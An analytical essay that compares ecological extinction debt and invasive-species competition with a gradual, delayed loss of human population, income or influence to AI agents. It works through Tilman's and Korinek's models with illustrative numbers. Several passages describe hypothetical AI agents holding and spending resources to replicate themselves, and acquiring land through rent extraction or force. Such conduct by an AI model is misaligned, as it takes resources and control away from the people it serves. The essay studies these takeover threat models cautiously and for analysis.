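# Delayed, committed losses as a model for slow harm from AI competition for resources

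## What it means for a loss to be committed before it is visible

A committed loss is one that will follow from conditions already in place unless those conditions change. A wood of old trees in which no seedling survives is a simple example. In ecology, *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May and colleagues, 1994) used "extinction debt" for species that are still present, and may even be abundant, but will die out in what remains of their habitat. Whether something similar could happen to people is an open question. AI agents are AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps and can use resources, with or without a person directing each step. If they gradually took over energy, land, computing power and paid work, the harm to people might be committed long before population or income fell.

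### Committed, realized and irreversible

Suppose a wood holds 1,000 trees of evenly spread ages, each tree lives 200 years, and until now a seedling has replaced every tree that died. Then deer arrive and eat all the seedlings. Five trees still die each year, but nothing replaces them. After ten years 950 trees are left and the wood looks much the same. The committed loss is all 1,000 trees. The realized loss, which has already happened and can be counted, is 50. The response time (ecologists say "relaxation time") is how long a quantity takes to settle after its conditions change, and here it is the lifespan of a tree. If the deer had been eating annual flowers instead, the loss would have been complete and obvious within a year or two.

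Let N₀ be the starting level, N(t) the level at time t, and N* the level at which the quantity would settle under present conditions. The committed loss is N₀ − N*, the realized loss is N₀ − N(t), and the loss still to come is N(t) − N*. How visible the loss is depends on what people count, so a forester who counted seedlings instead of trunks would have known about it in the first spring.

A committed loss is different from a likely one. If the forester sees deer in the next valley and says that the wood will probably be lost, she is making a forecast, which has to allow for the chance that somebody builds a fence. Once the deer are in the wood, she can say that it will be lost if they stay. That conditional statement can be certainly true even when the loss itself is unlikely, for example because a fence is already on order.

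Calling the loss irreversible is a much stronger claim than calling it committed. It means that nothing anyone could still do would prevent the loss, perhaps because the last trees have grown too old to bear seed. *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (2018) cites a case from the ecologist Ilkka Hanski, who modelled forest species in Finland. In his model, restoring their habitat immediately saved the species, but the same restoration 30 years later did not. The species were already in extinction debt at the earlier date, but restoration could still prevent their loss.

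The term "committed" also does not specify which conditions stay the same. Suppose the estate feeds its deer through the winter, and most of the herd would starve or leave without the feed. If the herd stays the same size, N* is zero and the wood eventually loses all its trees. If the feeding instead stops today, the herd shrinks over a few years and the wood loses perhaps 25 trees, which seedlings then replace. The committed loss can therefore correctly be given as 1,000 trees or none, depending on which assumption is used.

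### Warming still to come

This confusion was once widespread in climate science but has mostly been cleared up. Matthews (2023), in *How much additional global warming should we expect from past CO2 emissions?*, traces it to how researchers built climate models. For a long time, the models took the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air as an input and had no carbon cycle, so modellers could hold the concentration constant but could not simulate an end to emissions. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported simulations that held the atmosphere at its composition in 2000. The modelled climate still warmed by about 0.5°C over 100 years as its slower parts adjusted. Many people, including scientists, took this to mean that the warming would happen however fast emissions fell.

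The runs had tested a constant concentration of carbon dioxide, not zero emissions. Land and oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so holding its concentration constant requires continued emissions, initially at around 30% of the current global rate, according to *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?* (Hausfather, 2021).

If carbon dioxide emissions stop altogether, the oceans keep warming and take less heat out of the air as they do, which raises surface temperatures. The land and oceans also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers surface temperatures. By chance, these two slow effects roughly cancel. Hausfather describes a comparison of 18 models in which emissions stopped after about 2°C of warming. Fifty years later, the change in temperature ranged from 0.3°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming, with an average very close to zero.

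Later estimates lean towards cooling. Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, filtered out natural variability and found a median change of −0.19°C after 50 years, with a range of −0.44°C to 0.04°C. The result also depends on which gases are counted. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) describes a study by Nathaniel Tarshish and co-authors in which the world balances all its greenhouse gas emissions with removals this century and keeps them balanced. Temperature then falls by at least 0.6°C over the following centuries, because the warming from methane and other short-lived gases fades. Dvorak, Armour and colleagues, in *Estimating the timing of geophysical commitment to 1.5 and 2.0 °C*, find that if people also stopped emitting the fine particles that reflect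 sunlight, warming would peak within a decade and slow cooling would follow.

These differences affect whether the world is already committed to passing the 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.38°C. The further 0.4 to 0.5°C that models give for constant concentrations would take warming past the limit, but the central estimate for zero carbon dioxide emissions would keep it below 1.5°C.

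Nobody can stop emitting overnight, so Matthews adds another baseline, the emissions expected from existing power plants and other equipment. Unless owners retire some of this equipment early, it alone is enough to bring the world to the most ambitious Paris targets or past them. This inertia comes from machines, companies and political systems, and people can in principle overcome it. *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (Matthews and Solomon, 2013) had made the related point that the warming that has already occurred will last for at least 1,000 years but does not make further warming inevitable.

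A claim that people are committed to losing out to AI agents also needs to specify what it holds fixed. This could be the data centres that exist today or the rate at which companies build new ones, which is a far stronger assumption. The AI case also has no obvious counterpart to heat stored in the deep ocean. If a commitment exists, it probably comes from contracts, equipment, laws and lost skills, which makes it more like the commitment from power plants.

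How much loss is already committed depends as much on which quantity is measured as on the baseline. Once carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, temperature stays roughly steady, but the sea keeps rising for centuries, by at least 80 cm on some of the estimates that Hausfather reports. This can cause a great deal of flooding even with almost no further warming.

### What people could lose

The human population could shrink, living standards could fall, and people could lose influence over events. An argument that one of these losses will occur does not show that the others will.

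A committed loss of population is the literal counterpart of extinction debt, and the hardest loss to argue for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. People live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. An argument for extinction therefore needs a mechanism that reaches the survivors, in addition to whatever brought down their institutions.

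Influence is harder to define. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes several things that people might mean by losing it. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. Under disenfranchisement, humans as a species no longer have a say in the decisions that shape civilisation. This could happen even if everyone were alive and well fed. Bales notes that it would also raise the risk of extinction, since many of those decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives. The most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative.

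Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while their living standards hold or rise. For example, if people receive 90 of an economy's 100 units of income, and later receive 180 after it grows to 1,000 units, their income has doubled but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%.

Absolute disempowerment means that people become unable to secure what they need. For example, a family might earn $40,000 a year and spend $30,000 of it on housing, food and power. Demand from data centres then pushes up land and electricity prices until the same goods cost $45,000. The family's income may have risen to $42,000, so a chart of its earnings would show progress even though it can no longer pay for the essentials. Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute depends largely on what a smaller share still buys, and also on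 whether those who hold the larger share use it to change the rules.

### Who directs the resources

People and AI agents compete for a resource when one's use of it leaves less for the other or raises its price. This can happen without hostility. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), by two finance researchers at MIT, treats related AI models as lineages. A lineage multiplies when companies deploy more copies of it or train new models on its outputs. It varies through training and competes with other lineages for computing power, capital and attention. Systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, even if none of them aims to reproduce.

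In one version of this competition, people who own AI systems direct resources to them. A company buys land and electricity for a data centre because it expects a profit. The family in the example loses the electricity to a machine, but the profit goes to shareholders. This is a conflict among people over distribution, and humanity as a whole need not have lost any income. The outcome could change if the owners changed their minds, or through taxes or planning rules.

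In the other version, AI agents hold and spend resources for themselves. An agent might earn money, pay for its own computing power and spend the surplus on more copies of itself, with no person entitled to any of it. Lo and Zhao's model includes such systems. A "self-directed" instance uses everything it has to replicate itself, while an "aligned" one gives up some of its resources to serve people. In the model, AI cannot drive the human population to zero as long as AI lineages need people to restore them after failures, because a shrinking population also weakens the AI that depends on it. This protection no longer holds once AI can restore itself.

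There is no sharp line between owners directing resources and AI agents holding them. An owner may give an agent a budget and standing instructions, then stop checking. The owner keeps legal title, but the agent makes the decisions. Whether a loss is committed depends on who could still change the conditions that lead to it. If owners direct the resources, a government can identify them and press them to change course. If agents hold the resources, people would first need enough power to take them back.

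Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, is mainly concerned with agents that have their own aims. She expects people to lose to them in familiar ways, as workers and investors and in politics and persuasion. She finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy. The argument is weakest where it moves from losing at work to losing in these other areas. Pensioners hold property and votes today without competing for jobs, because law and custom protect both. Grace's argument requires those protections to fail too, which may happen but does not follow from unemployment alone.

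### Where the comparison comes from

No published work appears to apply extinction debt to competition between people and AI agents. Several writers have covered part of the idea, either the competition or the delay.

The competitive half is familiar as the "second species" argument, which AI Impacts, a research group, records in versions by Richard Ngo (2020) and Joe Carlsmith (2024). The argument is that advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this should worry us. Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic". Bardi takes the ecology more literally in *The Limits to AIs*, starting from Georgii Gause's 1934 experiment, in which two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* shared a flask and a food supply until one died out. He thinks that people and AI systems compete for land, but only for a while, since AI systems will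 find better sources of energy in space. If he is right, the response time matters a great deal, because a population that takes generations to decline could outlast a few decades of competition.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a "capability debt", a delayed loss of a society's own competence that doesn't require any rival to gain. Organisations replace workers with AI and save money immediately, while the skills needed to maintain their systems gradually disappear unnoticed.

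A saying from AI safety forums comes closer: "The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over." It means that the point of no return comes when AI is too well established for people to dislodge, which could be well before any visible disaster. Fagot, a commenter on the forum site GreaterWrong, replied that this point has arguably already passed, given the economic and political forces behind the race to build AI. The strength of those forces can show that a loss is committed if they continue, but he hasn't shown that nobody can stop them, which he would need to do to show that the loss is irreversible.

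Lo and Zhao's model is the most closely related formal model, although it describes coevolution rather than extinction debt. In it, natural selection can favour AI that gives people some help, but too little to stop their decline. A smaller human population has less to offer the AI lineages that help it, so those lineages benefit less from helping, and the decline can speed up.

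## How competition can doom a species that is still common

In the wood where deer ate every seedling, nothing replaced the trees that died. Most declining populations still reproduce, but slightly too slowly to replace their losses, so their fate is much harder to see. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* starts from a simple model of such populations.

### Too few places to settle

Imagine a wood divided into sites, each with room for one oak. Let p be the share of sites that hold an oak, and D the share that builders have paved over. Oaks die at a rate m. They scatter acorns at random across the whole wood, and each oak would start new oaks at a rate c if every site were free. In fact only a share 1 − D − p of the sites is both unpaved and free, and acorns that land anywhere else fail. The share of sites with oaks therefore changes as

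dp/dt = c p (1 − D − p) − m p

The first term represents new oaks and the second represents deaths. They balance when p = 1 − D − m/c, which is above zero only if D is below 1 − m/c. The persistence threshold, the amount of habitat below which a population cannot last, is therefore an unpaved share of m/c.

*Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* uses c = 0.25 and m = 0.1 in a slightly more complicated version of the model. With these values, an oak lives for 10 time units on average and would start 2.5 successors in that time if every site were free. It must start at least one to replace itself, so at least 40% of sites must be free. In an undamaged wood, oaks spread until they fill the other 60%. If builders pave 60% or more of the sites, even a lone oak has too few free sites to replace itself, and the population declines towards zero.

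How long this takes depends on how far the paving has gone past the threshold. When few oaks are left, they barely compete for space, and p shrinks at a steady rate of m − c(1 − D). With 65% of the wood paved, that rate is 0.0125, so the number of oaks halves about every 55 time units. With 80% paved, it halves every 14. Decline is slowest just past the threshold because births almost keep up with deaths. For every 100 oaks that die, about 88 new ones grow at 65% paving, but only 50 at 80%.

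The length of a time unit depends on the species. If oaks live 200 years on average, one unit is 20 years and the half-life at 65% paving is about 1,100 years. For a herb that lives ten years, the half-life would be about 55 years. The model predicts very long delays for long-lived species that have lost only slightly too much habitat.

Counting the oaks is a poor way to find out whether they are doomed. Immediately after 55% of one wood and 65% of another are paved, oaks in both still stand on 60% of the remaining sites, as before. Their numbers then fall quickly because the surviving oaks still compete with each other, now for a smaller area. After 14 time units, the first wood has lost 41% of the oaks that survived the paving and the second has lost 50%. Yet the first population will settle at a low level and last indefinitely, while the second will die out. Someone who had measured c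 and m could have predicted both outcomes immediately after the paving.

### Which species goes first

Tilman and his co-authors were mainly interested in what happens when many species share the habitat. They ranked species by competitive strength and assumed that a stronger species always takes a site from a weaker one. The weaker species survive because they spread faster and reach free sites first.

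Suppose birches share the wood with the oaks. They die at the same rate and spread four times as fast (c = 1), but lose any site where an acorn lands. In the undamaged wood, oaks are the more common tree, with 60% of the sites to the birches' 15%. The birches don't affect the oaks, so the oaks' threshold is still 60% paving, while birches can survive up to 90%. At 60% paving, the oaks eventually disappear and the birches, no longer competing with them, double from 15% to 30% of the original sites.

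With more species, the model predicts extinctions in order, from the best competitor to the worst. It also predicts that a given amount of further destruction causes more extinctions in a habitat that is already badly fragmented.

The order of extinctions has attracted more criticism than the delay. Loehle and Li (1996), in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, pointed out that because seeds land at random in the model, destroying a share D of the sites has the same effect as making that share of every species' seeds fail. This is realistic if somebody scatters large stones over a meadow, but not if they clear one big field. In an example from Loehle's manuscript of the paper, a square of 30 by 30 sites is destroyed in the middle of a 100 by 100 grid. This removes 9% of the habitat, but only plants along the edge of the square lose seeds to it, and the average loss of reproduction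 among the survivors is 0.66%. The model therefore greatly overstates the number of extinctions when habitat survives in large blocks.

Loehle and Li still expect extinction debt in some landscapes. In larger fragments such as forest woodlots, the model's assumptions fail, but very rare and isolated species still disappear gradually by chance. If people repeatedly clear random patches, as in slash-and-burn farming, the debt is even larger than Tilman and his co-authors calculated. But when a whole region loses habitat, Loehle and Li expect all kinds of species to disappear quickly.

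Their reading of D also makes the model more relevant to people, because it no longer has to be about land. Pollution that reduces fertility would have the same effect as paving over land. In a skilled trade, D might be the share of apprentices who cannot find a post.

McCarthy, Lindenmayer and Drechsler (1997), in *Extinction debts and risks faced by abundant species*, questioned whether good competitors are poor dispersers and whether they are the most abundant species. They cited fragmented habitats in which rare species and poor competitors were the vulnerable ones. The assumption about dispersal matters a great deal, because in the model in *Extinction Debt in Source-Sink Metacommunities*, where all species disperse equally well, the best competitors suffer least from habitat loss and some even become more common.

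The result that dominant species are in particular danger depends on those species spreading slowly. Humans have settled almost every part of the world, so their dominance is not a reason to think they are in particular danger. The persistence threshold and the slow decline just beyond it don't depend on this assumption, because they appear even in the model with one species.

### Losing habitat to a competitor

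Invasive plants are a closer parallel to AI agents than paving is, because they take resources and use them to multiply. One of the largest plant invasions took place in California, where Mediterranean grasses and herbs now dominate nearly all of the original 9.2 million hectares of grassland, according to Seabloom and colleagues. Many native plants survive only on patches of poor soil derived from serpentine rock, which the invasive plants generally cannot colonize.

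These patches might be permanent refuges, or the native plants might be dying out in them too slowly for anyone to notice. In *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013), Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine investigated this by combining field measurements from a Californian reserve with a model of how often native plants die out in a patch and how often seeds from elsewhere recolonise it. Their model is the oak model on a larger scale. Each site is a whole patch of ground, m is the rate at which local populations die out, and c is the rate at which they found new ones.

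They found that the invasion had greatly reduced the native plants' chances of long-term survival, for two reasons. First, it shrank the refuges. Small refuges produce fewer seeds, and their populations die out more often. In a conference abstract on the project, in *Transforming Landscapes*, Gilbert and Levine (2010) reported that good habitat produces up to three times as much seed as poor habitat and is also the most heavily invaded.

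The other reason is that the invasion removed native plants that had grown between the refuges. These populations could not have sustained themselves without seed from outside, but they passed seeds on and so linked one refuge to another. Gilbert and Levine estimated that losing them reduced the rate of colonisation by up to 90% for some species.

In the oak model, a fall of that size would doom the population even if no sites were paved. It would cut c by 90%, from 0.25 to 0.025, far below the death rate of 0.1, so the population could not replace itself. A fall of 60% would be enough. A competitor can therefore doom a species by cutting the connections between the places where it lives, even if it takes over none of them.

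In the model, even native plants that were certain to die out could take hundreds of years to do so. Gilbert and Levine concluded that many invasions are too recent for anyone to have seen their full effects. These extinctions are projected from measurements in one landscape, and no one has watched the process run to its end. The University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants* describes how people could help by creating patches of habitat, too poor for the invaders, as bridges between the refuges.

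### Six steps to extinction

If invaders doom native plants only after centuries, there should be many species part of the way there. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, divide the route into six stages, which they call thresholds:

1. Plants die faster than new ones grow or arrive, so numbers fall.
2. No living plants remain in at least one place, although their seeds survive in the soil there.
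3. The seeds are gone too, and at least one local population is extinct.
4. No living plants remain anywhere in the wild, only buried seeds.
5. Nothing remains in the wild, though gardens or seed stores may still hold the species.
6. The species is extinct.

Downey and Richardson found no extinction of a native plant that could be attributed entirely or directly to invading plants, but they found abundant evidence of species passing the earlier stages. For example, at a New Zealand site invaded by a climbing clematis, 24% of the native plant species could not be found after 26 years. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but no tall trees. The trees may have been unharmed, or 26 years may have been too short for them to die. In the United States, three perennial herbs growing among an invasive honeysuckle survived as well as before but produced fewer seeds, as would happen at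 the start of a long decline.

The lack of extinctions is also what one would expect if competition rarely kills off a species. Sax and Gaines, in *Species Invasions and Extinction*, compare competitors with predators on islands. Introduced predators have wiped out many native animals there, while competition from introduced plants has caused few extinctions of native plants, even though oceanic islands now have about as many naturalised plant species as native ones. A long delay could explain part of this contrast, since predators kill adults and competitors mostly prevent adults from being replaced when they die. But most native plants may simply survive in smaller numbers.

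Geography is another reason for doubt, because an invader has to affect a species everywhere it grows to eliminate it. Downey and Richardson think this is unlikely for a widespread plant. AI agents that competed with people through land and electricity prices might reach further than a grass can, but they would probably leave alone places they had no use for, as the Mediterranean grasses leave the serpentine. Whether people could last there would then depend on how large and well connected those places were, as it does for the Californian plants.

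### When displacement is complete

The fossil record suggests that newcomers do not usually eliminate their competitors. When land connections let many species move between continents, competition caused few extinctions, if any. A common explanation is that every species faces the same trade-offs, so no newcomer can be better at everything, and natives keep a place where they do best. For example, a plant that puts more into seeds has less left for roots and leaves.

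Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, argue that humans can help an invader escape these trade-offs. People plant some species repeatedly, so their seed supply no longer depends on how well the plants already there reproduce. People also move plants without the diseases that held them back. Catford and colleagues cite a comparison of 473 European plants established in the United States, which found that they carry on average 84% fewer fungi and 24% fewer viruses there than in Europe.

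They tested the argument in simulated communities of 20 species. Of 500 million random communities, they found only 250 in which all 20 species could coexist stably. In each of those 250, they gave one species either an outside supply of seed or a lower death rate.

In one community, Catford and colleagues chose the tenth-best competitor as the invader. The nine stronger species were unaffected. Of the ten weaker ones, three died out when the outside supply was enough to settle 2.5% of an empty plot, five at 5%, and seven at 10%. When the supply was raised or the invader's death rate lowered far enough, all ten died out. To displace all the natives, an invader would thus have to outcompete every one of them for the same sites and also have a large enough outside supply or a low enough death rate.

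Planting oaks can doom the birches even though someone watching the oaks would see only modest growth in an already common species. Suppose the wood has no paving and foresters start planting oaks at a rate that would settle 5% of an empty wood per time unit. The oaks increase from 60% of the sites to 69%, and the birches, which held 15%, eventually die out. When birches are rare, they win only 96 new sites for every 100 they lose, so their numbers halve about every 56 time units.

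The same logic could apply to AI companies that build data centres with investors' money before AI has earned enough to pay for them. Their expansion does not depend on income from what they have already built, just as planted oaks do not depend on local acorns. The effect on competitors depends on how long such a supply lasts. In the simulations, a temporary supply of seed reduced the other species' numbers for many generations, but most of their populations could eventually recover.

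There are good reasons not to apply the prediction too widely. Catford and colleagues assume a perfect ranking of competitors that all need the same resources at the same time. Most introduced species never become dominant, and competition from them has rarely caused global extinctions so far. The prediction applies best to an invader whose needs closely resemble the natives' needs. People and AI agents both need land and electricity, but AI agents do not eat, and they gain nothing from many of the places and goods that people value.

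Other pressures make displacement more likely. When the simulations also raised every species' death rate to represent disturbances such as fire, trampling or storms, the invader generally caused more extinctions, and sooner. A native population could therefore survive either the invader or the disturbance alone but die out when it faced both.

### How to detect a hidden debt

It is easy to claim that a thriving species is doomed, because its survival so far is never evidence against the claim. The claim is useful only if it implies a prediction that could turn out to be false. Ecologists have found several ways to make such predictions.

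One way to detect delayed losses is to compare the present number of species with maps of past habitat. If species respond quickly to habitat loss, the number in a meadow should depend on its current size. If many species are still dying out there, the number should depend more on the meadow's past size. Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues (2010), in *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, applied this test to 147 grasslands in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden.

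The researchers used aerial photographs, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, to measure each grassland and the similar grassland within two kilometres of its centre, and compared these with photographs taken between 1999 and 2007. Over that time, the grasslands shrank by an average of 18% in the least affected country and 80% in the most affected. Surveyors recorded 872 plant species and 140 species of butterflies and burnet moths. The researchers analysed only the 404 plants and 76 butterflies and moths that depend on or clearly prefer this kind of grassland, because the others can live elsewhere.

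Krauss and colleagues then fitted every combination of past and present areas to the number of species, and scored each measure from 0 to 1 by how much the best-fitting combinations relied on it. For plants, the past area of the grassland scored 0.97 and the other measures between 0.54 and 0.58. For butterflies, the present area scored almost 1 and the past area only 0.31. The oak model would predict this pattern, because most of the plants live for many years and the butterflies do not. The butterflies had probably already suffered most of their losses, while the plants still had losses to come.

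The butterfly result is most relevant to the objection that a debt can always be claimed, because the same test on the same sites found a debt in one group and none in the other. Species that do not depend on grassland also showed no sign of a debt.

The evidence for an extinction debt in plants is weaker than those scores might suggest. When countries were considered separately, only Germany showed any sign of a debt, and it was weak. Past and present habitat areas were correlated in most countries, which makes their effects hard to separate, and Krauss and colleagues could not calculate how many species would eventually disappear. They also note that an earlier study of Belgian grasslands found no debt. Lifespan may not explain the difference between plants and butterflies, because butterflies also depend on particular plants for food and can fly away from a place that no longer suits them.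 If the surviving butterflies depend on plants that later disappear, some of them will disappear too.

Another test compares places that lost their habitat at different times. Intensive forestry in Finland spread from south to north, and Hanski used the species already missing from the southernmost coast to predict which species would be lost further north. This prediction can also fail, if the northern forests keep their species for long enough. The test assumes that north and south differ little except in when they lost their habitat.

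The most direct approach is to measure births and deaths and project them forward, which means estimating c and m instead of counting oaks. According to *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander*, such data are often impractical to collect for species in rapid decline. The species that most often carry extinction debts, according to the same study, tend to be large, long-lived, slow to reproduce, rare, confined to a narrow habitat and poor at colonising new places. Humans share the first three of these traits but not the others.

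Researchers occasionally get to observe delayed extinctions as they happen. A dam in Thailand flooded a national park and turned dozens of forested hilltops into islands. David Woodruff of UC San Diego began monitoring their small mammals in 1990, soon after the flood. The native rats, mice and tree shrews seemed unaffected at first, but within 25 years all 12 species had disappeared from the small forest fragments. The forest area had shrunk, but an aggressive rat from nearby villages had also arrived, so it is unclear from this case how much of the loss competition caused.

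### Invasions that receded

A projection from present conditions can also be wrong because those conditions change by themselves. Hallett, Farrer and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial refugia, invasion, and climate change*, studied a 31-year record of plants on Californian serpentine, the same kind of refuge that Gilbert and Levine were concerned about. A Mediterranean grass, *Bromus hordeaceus*, invaded several times. Each time it receded without anyone removing it, because dry periods came before it could take over permanently. The native plants responded much less to rainfall.

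An ecologist who had measured only the invasion years could have projected the loss of the native plants, and the projection would have been correct if the climate had stayed wet. Showing that a loss is committed therefore requires measurements that cover the competitor's bad years as well as its good ones. For AI agents, that would mean measuring through a slump in investment as well as a boom.

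The refuges were still vulnerable to nitrogen pollution, which fertilises the poor soil that had kept the grasses out. Hallett and colleagues contrast the temporary invasions with earlier findings that non-native plants took over the polluted refuges completely.

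## When people lose out in an economy shared with AI agents: a worked model

The grasses that invaded California took ground from the native plants without benefiting them. Competitors in an economy can also trade, so people might gain from sharing the world with AI agents even while giving up land and energy to them. The economist Anton Korinek's model in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) shows how much this depends on who owns the resources. The model describes people and machines in exactly the same way. Both work, and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply.

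The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population grows until its members have barely enough to live on. Korinek asks what happens when two such populations draw on the same land and energy.

### One equation for people and machines

In the simplest version of the model, people and machines together produce

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is the economy's output of a single all-purpose good, which people eat and machines use for power and repairs. T is the amount of a fixed resource, such as land, whose supply cannot readily increase. L_h is the number of people and L_m is the number of machines. A_h is the amount of work each person does, and A_m is the amount each machine does. The equation adds human and machine work, so a machine can replace a person in any job.

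The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output depends on the fixed resource. If α is 0, land doesn't matter, and doubling the number of workers doubles output. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of workers raises output by only 41%, because each has less land to work with. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive a share α of output as rent, and the remaining 1 − α pays for work, whether people or machines do it.

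Korinek multiplies the number of people in each period by a growth factor that rises with the resources each person gets, and he treats machines the same way. The subsistence level, s_h for people and s_m for machines, is the amount at which the growth factor equals one and numbers hold steady. Machines don't need desires for this to work, because a company that builds more of them whenever they earn more than they cost would produce the same growth.

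In a steady state, output is just enough to maintain everybody and everything:

s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y

Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this equation. Korinek calls the efficient ones the "dynamic Malthusian frontier". Along it, the economy can support more people only if it supports fewer machines. A society's position on the frontier depends on who commands the resources.

### A world that supports 100 people

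The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Korinek. Let α = 0.5, T = 1 and A_h = A_m = 1, and let a person's subsistence level be 0.1. Output is then the square root of the total number of workers. Without machines, the economy supports 100 people, who produce 10 units, or 0.1 each. One more worker would add about 0.05, which is the wage in a competitive market. People therefore get half of what they need from wages and half from rent.

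If machines also need 0.1 each, they are economically identical to people. The economy still supports 100 workers in total, and each machine displaces one person. Nobody would build such a machine for profit, because it adds 0.05 to output and uses 0.1.

Now suppose that a machine needs only 0.01 and that people own all of T. Owners keep adding machines until one more would earn only its upkeep, which happens when there are 2,500 workers and the wage has fallen to 0.01. Output is 50 units, five times as much as before. The 2,222 machines use 22 of them, and the other 28 support 278 people, nearly three times as many as the economy could support without machines. But the wage is now a tenth of the subsistence level, and people live almost entirely on rent, so anyone without a share of the land could not survive.

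Machines increase the number of people an economy can support if (1 − α)A_m/s_m is greater than A_h/s_h. In this example, this happens when each machine needs less than 0.05.

Korinek gives two readings of the case in which people own all the land. People may own the machines too, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", earning a wage that only just maintains them. Both give the same numbers. The outcome changes when machines own some of the land, because they then spend its rent on more machines:

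| Share of T that people own | People | Machines | Output | Wage as a share of human subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before machines exist | 100 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 278 | 2,222 | 50 | 10% |
| Half | 203 | 5,560 | 76 | 6.6% |
| A tenth | 50 | 9,022 | 95 | 5.2% |
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 5% |

Losing half the land reduces the human population by only about a quarter, because the extra machines make land more valuable and people receive half of a larger total rent. But if people lose nine-tenths of the land, they are worse off than if there had been no machines, since the economy then supports only 50 people.

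Output rises as people disappear, and it is twice as high when people own nothing as when they own everything. Economic growth would therefore be no sign that people were safe. Korinek rejects the common objection that the economy would collapse without human customers. In the bottom row of the table, the economy continues without them because 10,000 machines produce 100 units and use all of them.

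The oaks in the ecological model died out once builders had paved over 60% of their sites. Korinek's model has no such threshold. If people kept only 1% of the land, it would still support about five of them. A population in his model can therefore be committed to a large decline without being committed to extinction, unless people lose everything or become too few to sustain themselves for some other reason.

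The assumption that people multiply until they reach subsistence is also doubtful. In rich countries, population growth has not used up the gains from higher productivity over the past two centuries. If the 100 original people owned all the land and chose not to multiply, they could run 2,400 machines and have 0.26 units each, more than two and a half times what they need. The economy could therefore support at most 278 people, and a smaller population could be much richer.

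### A sale that takes decades to hurt

A change in ownership can commit people to a loss long before their numbers fall. Suppose the 278 people sell nine-tenths of their land to machines in return for 20 annual payments, each equal to the land's rent for that year. For those 20 years, the machines hand over all the rent on the land they have bought, so people still receive 0.1 each and still replace themselves.

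When the payments end, each person's income falls to 0.019, with 0.01 from wages and 0.009 from rent on the land that people kept. At that income the population must shrink, eventually settling at about 50. The committed loss has been 228 people since the day of the sale, provided that nobody reverses the sale or taxes the new owners. None of that loss was realized in the first 20 years, although the change appeared in the land register immediately.

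The population then falls slowly. Suppose that people live to 80, that their ages are evenly spread, and that they have no children while their income is below the subsistence level. Ten years after the payments end, 243 of them are still alive. The subsistence level here has to mean the income at which people raise enough children to replace themselves, because if it meant the edge of starvation, they would die much sooner.

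Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, expect the decline to come from such choices about children rather than from the literal starvation Malthus described. A growing number of people would decide that they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children, and would have too few children to maintain the population.

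They also give two reasons why people might agree to a sale like this. People may be less patient than AI systems and so put less value on income in the distant future. AI systems may also earn more from land than people can, and so offer more for it than any human buyer would. Machines could also gain resources without a sale. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, mentions using superior intelligence to extract rents, and using force. Whether people would lose control of resources in any of these ways is a separate question from what would follow if they did.

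In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, the early stages look good for most people. AI systems put little pressure on the prices of scarce resources, and many of the materials they need, such as silicon, are of little interest to people. Humanity as a whole benefits from their productivity, although workers without useful skills already lose income. As AI systems multiply, they bid up the prices of land and energy until many people can no longer afford enough of either.

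Korinek and Stiglitz call this part of their paper speculative and ask readers for "a certain suspension of disbelief". They also point out that the squeeze could be delayed, because people use only about 0.1% of the energy the Earth receives from the sun, and AI could greatly increase the supply before reaching that limit. In the model, this would increase T. The economy could then support more people and machines, but people would benefit only if they owned some of the new supply or could earn enough to buy it.

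### Three ways out

Korinek then considers what happens if machines keep becoming more productive. In a more general version of the model with many goods, he concludes that human wages and the human population both tend towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds.

One is that people keep all the property. Suppose that each machine in the worked example becomes ten times as productive (A_m = 10) while its needs stay the same. If people own all of T, the economy can support about 2,525 of them, up from 278. The wage falls to 1% of the subsistence level, but people do not depend on it.

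People are also safe if AI agents have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to produce what people consume. These resources are like the serpentine soil that the Mediterranean grasses left alone. The condition is hard to meet because it covers every fixed resource that goes into human goods. Farmland that was useless to AI agents would not be enough to keep people safe if farmers also needed electricity to pump water and make fertiliser.

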